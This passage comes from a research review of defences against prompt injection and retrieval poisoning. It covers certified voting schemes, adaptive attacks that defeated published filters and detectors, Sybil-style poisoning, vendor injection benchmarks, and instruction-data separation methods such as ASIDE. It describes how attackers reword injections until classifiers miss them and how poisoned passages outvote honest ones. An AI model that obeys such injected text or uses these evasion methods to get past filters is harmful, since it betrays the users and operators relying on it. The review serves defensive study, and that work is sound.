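| New documents used without condensing them | 62.0 | 10.0 |
| Without the model's own knowledge | 68.0 | 14.0 |

The "consistency filter" is the stage 1 filter, which doesn't check whether documents agree in meaning. Removing it raised attack success from 5% to 12% on 100 questions. Differences of a few points may be chance. On HotpotQA, attack success was 14% in the main test and 17%, 19% and 20% in three further runs with different mixtures of poison. The larger effects of using several candidates and excluding the first documents are more certain.

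The second search often retrieved planted documents too. For 58% of the questions, at least one appeared in the new evidence, and this rose to 96% when the system could reuse the first documents, so the final stage still had to deal with false evidence. The model's memory probably helped a lot, since the same Llama model answered 81% of these questions correctly with no documents, slightly more than the 77% ShieldRAG achieved under attack.

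### What a vote can guarantee

All these results come from particular attacks, and another attack might do better. A certified defence has a proof that covers every attack within a stated limit. RobustRAG, which Xiang and colleagues published in May 2024, was the first certified defence for retrieved text.

Its main idea is to isolate the passages. The model answers the question once from each passage, so a planted passage can corrupt only the answer drawn from it. Software then combines the answers. When the possible answers are fixed in advance, the software can count votes.

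Suppose the system retrieves ten passages about the kettle and the possible answers are 30 days and 14 days. A few genuine passages are out of date and support 14 days. The table shows what the attacker can achieve by replacing some of the passages.

| Planted passages | Honest votes for 30 days | Honest votes for 14 days | Honest lead | Worst possible result | Guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
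| 1 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 7 to 3 | Yes |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 6 to 4 | Yes |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 to 5 | No |

The leading answer is certain to win if its lead among the honest passages is larger than the number of planted ones, whatever the planted passages contain, because each has only one vote. If the lead is three votes, an attacker with three planted passages can force a tie, so the guarantee no longer holds. Even when the guarantee holds, the winning answer may be false, because the leading answer among the honest passages may be false.

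Free-text answers are harder to count, because "30 days" and "customers have a month" may mean the same thing. RobustRAG has two ways to deal with this. The first extracts keywords from each answer and counts each keyword at most once per answer. The model then writes the final answer from the frequent keywords, without seeing the passages. The second adds up the probabilities that the model gives each possible next word when it reads each passage separately. No probability can exceed one, so each planted passage has a limited effect on the total.

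Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on ten passages per question, retrieved with Google Search, and assumed that one was malicious. They could certify a correct answer for 69–71% of multiple-choice questions, but for only 26–38% of questions with short free-text answers. When five of the ten passages could be malicious, they could certify none. RobustRAG did better than these minimums against actual attacks, which succeeded at most 15% of the time, with little loss of accuracy on short answers.

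Certification requires the uncorrupted passages and the correct answer, so a live system can't determine whether the guarantee covers a particular question. Isolation also makes it harder to combine facts from several passages, and Xiang and colleagues leave questions that require this to future work. RobustRAG took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG.

*ReliabilityRAG* (September 2025) also has the model answer from each document separately, but it uses the answers to choose documents. An NLI model checks which answers contradict each other, and the system looks for the largest set of documents whose answers don't conflict. In the paper's example, two of five documents are corrupted, and the sets {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 5} tie for largest. The system chooses the first because document 3 ranks above document 5 in the search results. The model then answers from the full text of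 the chosen documents, which preserves more information than keywords do.

The proof covers attacks on up to a fifth of the documents, or just under half if the NLI model detects contradictions perfectly. If the model makes few enough errors, the chance that the chosen set contains a poisoned document shrinks towards zero as the number of documents grows. With eight honest documents, the model's rate of false contradictions between two honest answers must be below about 6%. That may be hard to meet in practice, given how many clean documents this filter removed in Kumar and Sahaym's test.

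ReliabilityRAG kept most of its accuracy under attack in its own tests. With GPT-4o mini and ten documents from Natural Questions, it answered 66.0% of questions correctly without an attack, compared with 66.6% for ordinary RAG. When the top-ranked document contained an injected instruction, ReliabilityRAG answered 59.6% correctly, compared with 31.2% for ordinary RAG. The paper reports similar trends for false statements without instructions.

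For larger collections of results, ReliabilityRAG repeatedly samples a few documents and picks high-ranked ones more often, so its security depends heavily on the ranking. In one test with 50 documents, a malicious document ended up in the chosen set for 0.8% of the questions when it was ranked last and 61.4% when it was ranked first.

### When honest documents are not the majority

Xiang and colleagues state that these methods depend on having more honest passages that answer the question than malicious passages. Otherwise, they argue, even a person couldn't find the right answer from the passages alone.

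*ShieldRAG* goes beyond this limit in its tests by planting up to five documents per question and retrieving only five, so every retrieved document can be a planted one. The PoisonedRAG attack then succeeded 95% of the time against RobustRAG on Natural Questions with Mistral 12B. This doesn't contradict the proof, which doesn't cover such cases, but it shows that a certificate offers no protection when an attacker can exceed its limit.

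On rare topics, a few planted passages can outnumber the honest ones that answer the question. Suppose a question about refunds for a discontinued kettle retrieves ten passages, three of them planted. The other seven are honest, but if only two of those discuss refunds, the planted passages outnumber the useful ones. Retrieving more passages helps only if the additional ones are relevant. Xiang and colleagues found smaller gains beyond ten passages because lower-ranked ones add less information. Quan and colleagues warn that filtering may also be less reliable for users who write in low-resource languages.

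A model is less able to check news against its own knowledge, because the event may have happened after training. RobustRAG's tests include RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events. Without documents, the two open models gave correct short answers to 8% and 2% of the questions. RobustRAG could certify its answers to 31–38% of them with one malicious passage in ten, so voting can protect answers that the model doesn't already know. The test doesn't represent the first hours of an event, when there may be only a few reports and several may repeat the same early mistake.

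The correct source can be in the minority even without an attack. If the retailer extended its refund period from 14 to 30 days yesterday, one updated page may be outnumbered by six outdated ones. A vote would choose 14 days, and RAGSentinel might remove the updated page as an outlier. The basic version of ReliabilityRAG would also select the larger consistent set, because it uses rank only to break ties. *ReliabilityRAG* also suggests using the date of the last update, which could help in a company's own collection, where outsiders have less opportunity to falsify dates.

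Voting also treats passages as independent, although one person may have written several of them. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, studied this with groups of six false passages that support the same answer. ("Sybil" is a security term for one party posing as many.) A filter for shared words flagged every group of near-identical passages but no group with varied wording. A filter based on embeddings could flag 85.8% of the varied groups while also flagging 1.8% of harmless pairs on the same topic. When it flagged 98.6% of the varied groups, it also flagged 12.1% of the harmless pairs.

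Lee and Kim then gave a model ten passages for each of 500 questions. Six of the passages were false, two supported the correct answer and two were filler. The model gave the attacker's answer 4.0% of the time when the false passages were near-copies and 22.8% of the time when their wording varied. The false passages were therefore more effective when they appeared independent. In both cases, fewer than 20% of the answers were correct, and most of the others were refusals or different wrong answers. An attack success rate excludes both, so the 4.0% figure greatly understates the damage.

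### Slanted but true content

Poisoned documents can also slant an answer without stating anything false. If someone fills a collection with genuine complaints about one kettle, a chatbot may advise against buying it even though most buyers are satisfied. Checks for agreement and for factual errors are unlikely to flag the complaints, because they don't contradict each other or anything the model learned in training.

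Questions that ask for an opinion may also have no consistent majority to recover. *ReliabilityRAG* acknowledges that when a question has several valid answers, its method would favour the view of the highest-ranked documents. It suggests that a future version could detect several well-supported views and either present them all or ask the user to clarify the question. The question-answering tests in these papers score responses against one reference answer, so they don't measure whether a defence reduces slant.

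## How the defences fare against attackers who adapt

Most of the attack success rates reported so far come from fixed sets of attacks written in advance, so every defence faces the same text. An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the defence. If a stranger's comment on the kettle page has no effect on the chatbot, the stranger can reword it and post it again. Some developers, including SONAR's and MINE's, have tested their own systems against adaptive attacks, but tests by other researchers have often been much harsher.

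### What an adaptive test varies

An attacker may know nothing about the defence, or may have read the paper describing it. Security researchers usually assume the attacker knows the full design, so that a good result reflects the strength of the defence and not its secrecy.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access to the system. A white-box attacker can examine the model's parameters and internal states. A black-box attacker sees only the model's output, which includes probabilities at one level and is just the final text at the other. Attackers also differ in how many tries they get, which matters because an attacker who fails 99 times and succeeds once may still have achieved the goal.

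These conditions can change a result a lot. When Nasr and colleagues attacked the agent defence MELON, they succeeded 76% of the time without using any knowledge of how it works and 95% of the time with full knowledge. An attack success rate therefore means little unless the study states what the attacker knew, could see and could repeat.

### Twelve defences against a strong attacker

Nasr and colleagues (USENIX Security 2026) tested twelve published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The team's own attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

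Four of the defences were filters that classify text. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against Prompt Guard, ProtectAI's classifier and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Training the answering model to resist injections did not help much either. Meta-SecAlign, a model trained this way, let through 2% of the fixed attacks on AgentDojo but 96% of the adaptive ones. DataSentinel, the detector that PromptLocate relies on, also failed.

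The researchers used several kinds of automated search and held a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the participants together succeeded in all of them. A defence that withstands automated attacks may therefore still fail against people.

Nasr and colleagues tested the defences under demanding conditions. They set no tight limit on computing power, because they wanted to find out whether an attacker could break each defence, not how much computing power that would take. Their search also received the detector's confidence score after each try against the filters, which an outsider would rarely see. They warn against ranking the defences by these figures, because they tested each one on the benchmarks its developers had used. Two of the twelve defences mainly target jailbreaks, in which the user tries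 to get harmful output, so they have little to do with retrieved text.

Zhan, Fang and colleagues had already reported a similar result in 2025. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, they bypassed all eight of the defences they tested, with success rates above 50%.

### AutoDojo: a much weaker attacker

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker with fewer resources, which may be closer to what most real attackers have. This attacker doesn't know which defence is in place or what the user has asked for, and learns only whether each attempt succeeded. A language model revises the attack six times for each target.

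The table gives results in per cent for an agent running on GPT-4o mini. Progent and DRIFT work out from the user's request which tool calls the agent may make, and they block the others without judging any text.

| Defence | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded | User's tasks done, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 | 52.4 | 66.7 |
| Prompt Guard | 54.2 | 49.4 | 63.2 |
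| PIGuard | 0.0 | 28.0 | 43.9 |
| ProtectAI's classifier | 7.2 | 15.4 | 47.4 |
| DataFilter | 12.6 | 33.4 | 64.9 |
| Progent | 8.2 | 7.7 | 63.2 |
| DRIFT | 2.6 | 6.4 | 49.1 |

PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but let through 28.0% of the adaptive ones. In some rows the adaptive figure is lower than the fixed one because Ma and colleagues did not let their adaptive attacker reuse old attacks that worked. A real attacker could use old or new attacks, so the higher figure in each row is the better guide to the risk.

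With PIGuard, the agent also failed about a third of the tasks it could otherwise complete, although PIGuard lowered task completion by only two percentage points in the AgentWatcher comparison. Ma and colleagues used PIGuard to check each sentence separately and deleted those it flagged, which may explain part of the difference.

The choice of model can hide a defence's weaknesses. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agent and no defence, the fixed attacks succeeded only 0.3% of the time, so even a filter that did nothing would have scored almost perfectly. Ma and colleagues point out that these attacks have been public since AgentDojo's release and that newer models were probably trained on similar text.

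### Why delegated tasks are the hardest

PIGuard did worst on delegated tasks, in which the user tells the agent to do what a document says. The revised version of AutoDojo reports that adaptive attacks on these tasks succeeded 54.2% of the time. An earlier version reported 64.3%, compared with 23.6% on all other tasks. The figures are rough, since the earlier one comes from 42 cases built on six user tasks.

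A better filter could presumably lower the figure, but part of the problem comes from the request itself. With no defence, even the fixed attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time on delegated tasks in the revised version. The user has asked the agent to take its actions from the document, so the agent has no reason to reject a step it finds there. Ma and colleagues explain that the injected text no longer has to look like an instruction and can pass as ordinary data. In the to-do list that strangers can edit, for example, even a person might be unable to tell an added item from a genuine one.

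In the earlier version, Progent and DRIFT let through only 9.5% and 2.4% of adaptive attacks on delegated tasks with GPT-4o mini. A request to follow a document often names no action except reading, so these systems allow only reading, whatever the document contains. But this also prevents the agent from carrying out the document's legitimate steps. Progent was less effective when the agent ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where 21.4% of these attacks succeeded.

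### Simple filters that score zero

A defence can also score well because the test is easy. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, using a deliberately simple sanitiser. A language model receives the user's task and the result of each tool call, then rewrites the result without anything that looks like an injection. The sanitiser needs no training and uses the same prompt for every benchmark.

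On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent, the sanitiser reduced attack success from 57.7% to zero. The share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack also fell, from 83.0% to 74.1%. The sanitiser stopped every attack on a second benchmark and nearly every attack on a third. When such a simple method stops every attack in a benchmark, the benchmark can't show whether a more elaborate method is any better.

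The researchers also found scoring mistakes in the benchmarks, which can make a defence look better or worse than it is. Some AgentDojo attacks overwrite information that the user's task requires, such as the amount on a bill, so the agent fails the task even if it ignores the injection. Agent Security Bench, the only one of the four where many attacks (16.3%) still succeeded against the sanitiser, adds the attacker's tools to the agent's selection and then counts any use of them as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose its own tools, the attack success rate without any defence dropped from over 70% to 9.3%.

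The sanitiser's developers then tested it and PromptArmor in three stages on one part of AgentDojo, moving to a stronger attack only where a weaker one had failed. In the last stage, the attacker knew the defence and had ten rounds to revise its text. The attack success rate against the sanitiser rose from zero in the first stage to 30.0% by the end, and the rate against PromptArmor rose from 8.0% to 75.5%. Both rates had been close to zero on the same benchmark's fixed attacks. The developers were comparing their own system with another, and they say they couldn't fully reproduce PromptArmor's published results.

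### How to read a low number

Even when a test is fair, a result of zero doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. Suppose that a defence faces 208 attacks, the number of items in SONAR's main test, and none succeeds. If each attack has the same chance p of succeeding, independently of the others, then

P(no success in n tries) = (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1.4% and n at 208, this comes to about 5%, so by the usual 95% standard the test can't rule out a true rate as high as about 1.4%. This upper limit is approximately 3/n.

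The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded across 129 browser scenarios. If we treat each scenario as one try, the 95% upper confidence limit on the attack success rate is 2.3%.

The formula accounts only for chance and applies only if future attacks resemble those in the test. PIGuard's 0% on AutoDojo's fixed attacks came from 389 cases, which gives an upper limit of 0.8%. The rate against adaptive attacks was 28.0%, far above that limit, because the attacker had stopped using the kind of text in the test.

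Repetition also turns small rates into large ones. The chance of at least one success in k independent tries is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

so a 2% chance per try becomes about 64% over 50 tries. The tries need not all be aimed at one person. If 1 in 1,000 injected emails works and the attacker sends the email to 1,000 inboxes, we should expect about one success.

Real tries are not independent. According to VentureBeat, attackers who targeted Claude Opus 4.6 through a computer's graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first try and 78.6% of the time within 200 tries. If the tries had been independent, the success rate would have passed 90% by the twelfth. Some scenarios are probably much harder than others, so repeated tries add less than the formula predicts. An attacker who learns from each failure raises the success rate.

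### How current models do

Developers now publish results on how well the models themselves resist injections, which are relevant because a filter needs to catch fewer injections if the model ignores most of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports two kinds of test.

The first is a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, based on a public competition described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026). Participants tried to inject instructions into leading models, and Gray Swan kept 1,804 attacks that worked well across several of them. The benchmark measures the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of tries. The set of attacks is fixed, although people originally adapted them to other models.

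The second test uses an automated attacker, also from Gray Swan, on 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models, and it gets 200 tries at each. Anthropic ran this test with and without its injection probes, which check tool results before the model acts on them. The table gives percentages and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one try succeeded.

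| Model | Benchmark, 1 try | Benchmark, 15 tries | Automated attacker, no probes | Automated attacker, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 9.26 (31) | 2.05 (18) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 4.8 | 2.68 (27) | 0.39 (11) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 9.70 (31) | 2.42 (20) |

Fable 5.1 was the best of the three on the fixed benchmark but did much worse than Opus 5 against the automated attacker. Anthropic calls the conditions of the automated attacker test deliberately permissive, since real attackers rarely know the system they are attacking and each failed attempt increases the risk of detection.

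Among other developers' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash did best on the benchmark, with an attack success rate of 9.2% within 15 tries. Most were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic tested its models without protections specific to injection, while the others ran as their developers offer them to the public. The benchmark also changed between reports of Opus 5's rate within 15 tries, which The Decoder gave as 2.0% and the September card as 4.8%. The card's results covered 670 more attacks, and the testing conditions were different.

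Newer and smaller models have improved quickly. In its October summaries, Anthropic (2026) reports an attack success rate within 15 tries of 7.1% for Claude Haiku 5.5, down from 83.2% for Haiku 4.5, and 1.0% for Opus 5.5. Most of Haiku 5.5's remaining weakness was in operating a computer through its screen, where the rate was 24.4%. The rate was 4.0% for tool use, which is closer to reading retrieved text. An automated attacker trained against earlier Claude models succeeded in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tries.

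These results are harder to compare with other developers' own tests. In spring 2026, VentureBeat noted that Anthropic's card reported injection results separately for each setting, such as coding or browsing, and that other developers' cards did not. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood an adaptive attacker in 60% of tool-use scenarios over 150 tries. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

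### When stacked filters fail together

If one filter misses some attacks, an obvious remedy is to add a second. The chance that an attack passes both is

P(passes A and B) = P(passes A) × P(passes B, given that it passed A)

Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if their errors are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same attacks.

Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked against several guardrails combined. The three open classifiers they tested differ slightly in size and training data but were built in much the same way, so they are likely to miss the same attacks. Many of the successful attacks also looked harmless out of context. A detector could have caught them only by flagging far more legitimate text, and adding another detector of the same type doesn't change that.

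Layers that examine different things are less likely to fail together. Anthropic's coding agent runs probes on incoming text and uses a classifier to block dangerous actions, and the company argues that an attack would have to defeat both independently. That is plausible, since a harmless-looking sentence can still lead to a conspicuous action. Only a joint test against an adaptive attacker can establish how independent the two layers are.

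One safeguard can also weaken another. Fable 5.1's poor result against the automated attacker came almost entirely from a different safeguard, a classifier that sends risky cybersecurity requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the coding test, the older model handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response, and 9.77% of the attacks on it succeeded. None succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, though those requests may have been easier because the classifier had not flagged them.

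### What filters still achieve

Filters remain useful against attackers who don't adapt, and the web scans by Khodayari and colleagues and by Google suggest there are many such attackers. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are easy to deploy and block some unsophisticated attacks, and call them a useful but limited part of a defence. In the table above, Anthropic's probes cut the automated attacker's success rate by a factor of four to seven. Bhagwatkar and colleagues stress that their sanitiser failed mainly against the strongest and most resource-intensive of their three attacks.

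How much harder a filter makes an attacker's work is less clear. AutoDojo's attacker got past PIGuard 28.0% of the time with only six revisions per target and no knowledge of the defence. Ma and colleagues also argue that the feedback the attacker used is realistic. A thief who redirects payments, for example, can easily count the payments that arrive, though not the attempts that fail.

Ma and colleagues think it would be worthwhile for developers to train a detector on AutoDojo's attacks. But they add that an attacker could then run the same search against the improved detector, and could do so again after every later improvement, so they put more trust in limits on what the agent may do.

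He, Wang and colleagues suggest a different remedy in a June 2026 paper. They argue that near-zero attack success rates don't hold up partly because defences recognise particular attack patterns and don't assess whether each embedded instruction is relevant to the user's task. AutoDojo's results suggest that relevance is hard to judge reliably under attack. DataFilter reads the user's request along with the text, but the attack success rate against it still rose from 12.6% to 33.4% once the attacker adapted.

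## Whether content can be reliably separated from commands

Developers largely solved SQL injection, a website security problem much like prompt injection, without getting better at recognising attacks. Many websites keep their data in a database that takes commands in a language called SQL. In an SQL injection, an attacker types part of a command into an ordinary form field and the database runs it. One badly written field can let the attacker read or change the whole database.

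### Why the fix for databases doesn't carry over

Suppose the kettle retailer lets customers look up an order by its number. In an unsafe version, the program pastes whatever the customer typed into the text of an SQL command. The database receives a single string and can't tell which part came from the customer. A parameterised query keeps the two apart. The program first sends a command with a gap in it:

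`SELECT status FROM orders WHERE order_number = ?`

The database works out the structure of this command before it receives the customer's text. The program then supplies the text for the gap, and the database can only compare it with its stored order numbers. If the customer typed SQL, the search finds no matching order.

In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out that this method doesn't depend on recognising malicious input. It works because SQL has a formal grammar, so a parser can tell a command from a value. Ordinary language has no such grammar, and language models learn to follow instructions wherever they appear.

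In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns security professionals against expecting the same solution to work for both attacks. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far, and nothing in that process separates the operator's instructions from a retrieved page. Developers can train a model to prioritise instructions or mark part of the prompt as data, but this adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

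The resulting advice is to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. Operators can't remove the confusion from a language model, so they should reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks. Marking outside text as data can make attacks harder. David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases and puts more weight on ordinary software rules that limit what the system can do, whatever the model has read. Developers should also log failed tool calls, which may reveal an attacker who is still refining an attack. If an operator can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be unsuitable.

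This argument shows that a standard model's design doesn't enforce a boundary. How well a model can learn one is a question for experiments.

### How to measure separation

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, proposed a formal measure. They put the same short instruction, called a probe, in two different places. A model with good separation carries out the probe when it is among the instructions, and treats it as text to process when it is in the data. For a model g, the separation score is

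sep(g) = average of D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) )

where s is the task, d the data and x the probe. The first g(…) stands for the model's possible answers with the probe in the data, the second for its possible answers with the probe among the instructions, and D measures how much the two differ. A model that behaved identically in both cases would score zero.

It isn't practical to compare all possible answers, so the researchers also designed a simpler test that needs only the model's output. In one item, the task is to identify the sentiment of a sentence about a product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. The answer, "murder", is very unlikely to appear unless the model has answered the probe. The researchers call such a word a witness. Their dataset, SEP, contains 9,160 items of this kind, and the model answers each one twice, with the probe in a different part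 each time. The scores are

separation = (items with the witness only when the probe is an instruction) / (items with the witness when the probe is an instruction)

utility = (items with the witness when the probe is an instruction) / (all items)

A model that carries out 80 of 100 probes placed among the instructions has a utility of 80%. If it also carries out 20 of those 80 when they are placed in the data, its separation is 60/80, or 75%.

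Zverev and colleagues tested nine models, using the system prompt for instructions and the user's message for data. Separation ranged from 13.3% to 73.2%. GPT-4 scored 20.8%, well below the older GPT-3.5 at 56.6%, and larger or newer models in other families also tended to do worse. The researchers suggest that weaker models score higher because they have trouble doing both tasks at once and leave out the probe. They then tried three remedies, and the table gives the average results for the seven open models, in per cent.

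| Remedy | Separation | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5 | 67.8 |
| Best of several written prompts | 52.6 | 62.3 |
| Automatically optimised prompt | 44.7 | 69.9 |
| Further training | 95.5 | 50.0 |

Training almost closed the gap, but the models then carried out fewer of the probes they were supposed to. With a written prompt, GPT-4 did much better than the open models, and its separation rose to 95.3% and its utility to 96.6%. It may have had an advantage because it had generated much of the dataset. It still carried out hundreds of probes that it was told only to process.

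These models are old, so the method matters more now than the scores. Its probes are harmless questions that nobody has tried to make persuasive, so a high score is weak evidence that a model would resist an attacker who adapts. A model also gets full marks for skipping a probe in the data, even if the task required it to process that text. Hermon and colleagues designed the benchmark described earlier to expose this mistake.

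### Why labels in the prompt are not enough

Operators who use a model through a company's interface can't retrain it, so they often put labels around retrieved text and tell the model to treat it as data. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such labels useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. One reason is that the style of a text affects which speaker a model attributes it to more than the label does. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found this in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* by measuring models' internal states.

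Tests can easily overstate how well labels work. In *ResumeShield*, Barach (2026) put a labelled fence around a job applicant's CV and tested it on a simulated screening system whose model looks for commands only outside the fence. The fence reportedly stopped every attack, but this result follows from how the simulation works, so it is weak evidence about real models.

### Marking data inside the model

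A language model begins by turning each token into a vector, called an embedding. The word "send" normally has the same embedding in a user's request as in a web page. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, change this by rotating the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees:

(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …) → (−x₂, x₁, −x₄, x₃, …)

The application decides which tokens to rotate, based on where the text came from. In a RAG system, it would label every retrieved passage as data, and the passage's author could not change that label. The rotation adds no parameters, but the model needs further training to learn what it means. The researchers trained their models on about 52,000 ordinary instructions and inputs, which included no attacks. They gave the same training to comparison models that had only special tokens and a prompt to mark the data.

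The table gives SEP scores in per cent for four of the six models.

| Model | Separation, ordinary | Separation, ASIDE | Utility, ordinary | Utility, ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7 | 81.0 | 38.8 | 39.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3 | 80.9 | 60.3 | 61.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 41.8 | 64.1 | 71.7 | 72.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 45.3 | 71.4 | 58.9 | 66.3 |

The other two models also improved their separation but lost utility. Llama 3.1 8B reached 83.1% separation, while its utility fell from 70.3% to 63.0%. Mistral 7B gained 44.1 points of separation, while its utility fell from 45.0% to 25.3%. The ASIDE paper attributes Mistral's drop in utility to a fragile measure, since the same model did slightly better on a separate test of answer quality.

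ASIDE also made the models more resistant to injections, although their training had included none. On the text tasks of BIPIA, the average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9%. On another set of attacks, it fell from 45.6% to 28.1%, but the gain varied widely between models: the rate fell from 47.0% to 8.1% for Qwen 3 8B and only from 44.3% to 43.7% for Llama 2 7B.

In Llama 3.1 8B with ASIDE, a simple classifier could use the model's internal representations to tell instruction tokens from data tokens with perfect accuracy from the first layer. Yet of the probes the model could carry out as instructions, it still carried out about 17% when they appeared in the data. Its representations therefore distinguished the two sources of text, but its behaviour didn't always reflect the distinction. The rotation did influence its behaviour, because the model carried out almost twice as many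 probes when they had unrotated embeddings.

### A successor that changes attention

Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), three of whom also developed ASIDE, use the same kind of label at a different point in the model in *Heads of Security*. They give each attention head a few learned multipliers between 0 and 1 that scale its attention to trusted text, untrusted text and formatting. If a head divided its attention equally between the user's request and an injected command, a multiplier of 0.1 on untrusted text would cut the command's share from 50% to about 9%. Other heads can still attend to the untrusted text normally, so the model can use it to answer. Training adjusts only 46,080 numbers in a model with 70 billion parameters.

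To test this design, Shilov and colleagues trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever an injection worked. They repeated this against several targets and recorded the highest success rate any attacker achieved. Against GPT-OSS-20B, that rate was 97% without a defence, 85% after SecAlign training and 10% with Heads of Security. Against Llama 3.3 70B, the corresponding rates were 99%, 82% and 1%.

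The low figures may partly reflect how hard it was for the attacker to learn. An attacker trained directly against Heads of Security did worse than one trained against SecAlign, probably because it rarely succeeded and so got little feedback. In another test, where the attacker could use the model's internals, Heads of Security didn't stop the attacks, but the attacker needed about three times as much computing to succeed in half of the cases.

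Shilov and colleagues also adapted ASIDE to GPT-OSS-20B and retested it. The adapted model could no longer call tools properly, completing only 10% of the tasks on AgentDojo and almost none on three other agent benchmarks. ASIDE's original tests covered only single exchanges without tools, so its good utility scores there don't carry over to agents.

Heads of Security mostly preserved utility, but on one benchmark with changing tasks, Llama 3.3 70B completed 18.3% of the tasks, down from 33.7%. It also made GPT-OSS-20B worse at warning users. When asked to summarise emails and point out any injected instructions, the model flagged 3.1% of injections, down from 11.0%. In a small group of heads, training had increased attention to untrusted text, and with only those heads' multipliers switched on, the model flagged 28.2%. Resisting an injection and recognising one are therefore partly separate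 abilities, and training for resistance can weaken recognition.

### A theorem about perfect prevention

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that no amount of work inside a standard model can guarantee perfect protection. Their June 2026 paper concerns what they call control decisions, such as whether to refuse a request, call a tool or write to memory. They require that two pieces of untrusted text with the same meaning always lead to the same decisions:

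if u ≡ u′, then C(s, u) = C(s, u′)

where s is the operator's instructions, u and u′ are the two texts, and C gives the probabilities of the control decisions. For example, u′ might be the same text as u in a different character encoding. The theorem rests on three premises.

Untrusted text affects the model's output. An attention head adds up information from the whole prompt, so retrieved passages and the operator's instructions contribute to the same sums. The model couldn't answer from the passages if they contributed nothing.

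**The model can't perfectly tell where text came from.** It has to work this out from internal representations, and Pant and colleagues assume that those of trusted and untrusted text overlap. If half of the text is trusted, the smallest possible error rate is

P(error) = ½ · (1 − TV)

where TV is the total variation distance between the two sets of representations. It is 0 if their distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. At a distance of 0.9, even the best possible classifier is wrong 5% of the time. At 0.5 it is wrong 25% of the time, and at 0 it can only guess.

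Training can't cover every version of a text, because people can express or encode the same meaning in an unlimited, or at least enormous, number of ways. Nothing in the architecture makes the model treat the versions missing from training in the same way as those it was trained on.

Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism working only inside such a model can guarantee the property for all inputs, and therefore that none can prevent every prompt injection.

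### How much the theorem establishes

The theorem's standard is perfection, so a model that failed once in a billion attempts would fall short of it, as would one that failed half the time. Pant and colleagues say they don't consider all defences equally ineffective, and they recommend using several. The 5% in the example is the error rate in identifying where text came from, at a distance chosen for illustration, and not an attack success rate.

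The overlap between operators' instructions and users' messages is certain only at the model's input, where a token has the same embedding whoever wrote it. In three token vocabularies used by current models, between 62% and 82% of the tokens in operators' instructions also appeared in users' messages. Control decisions depend on later layers, which also take context into account, and the overlap in those layers is an assumption. Pant and colleagues support it with measurements from Llama 3.1 8B, but they used a different measure of distance. That measure can be below its maximum even when two distributions don't overlap, so their results don't prove the assumption.

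The required property is stability across encodings, which differs from resistance to injection. A model would satisfy it by obeying every injected command, however the attacker encoded it. It could also violate the property without ever obeying one, if its probability of refusing a request changed slightly with the encoding. In Pant and colleagues' experiment, two small models refused the harmful requests under all five types of attack. Their answers changed in length and phrasing, but the researchers acknowledge that this doesn't strictly violate the property, because the decision to refuse stayed the same.

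The last step of the proof also doesn't follow from the earlier ones. Pant and colleagues show that correct behaviour on a finite set of examples can't certify correct behaviour on all the others, and then conclude that the model does fail on some other example. A model could still behave correctly on all of them, even though the finite set can't certify it. Published attacks show that many real models do fail in this way, but they don't prove that every possible model does.

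The argument does support the claim that training on examples can't, by itself, provide a guarantee. This is weaker than impossibility, but it matters to an operator who needs assurance and not just a low failure rate.

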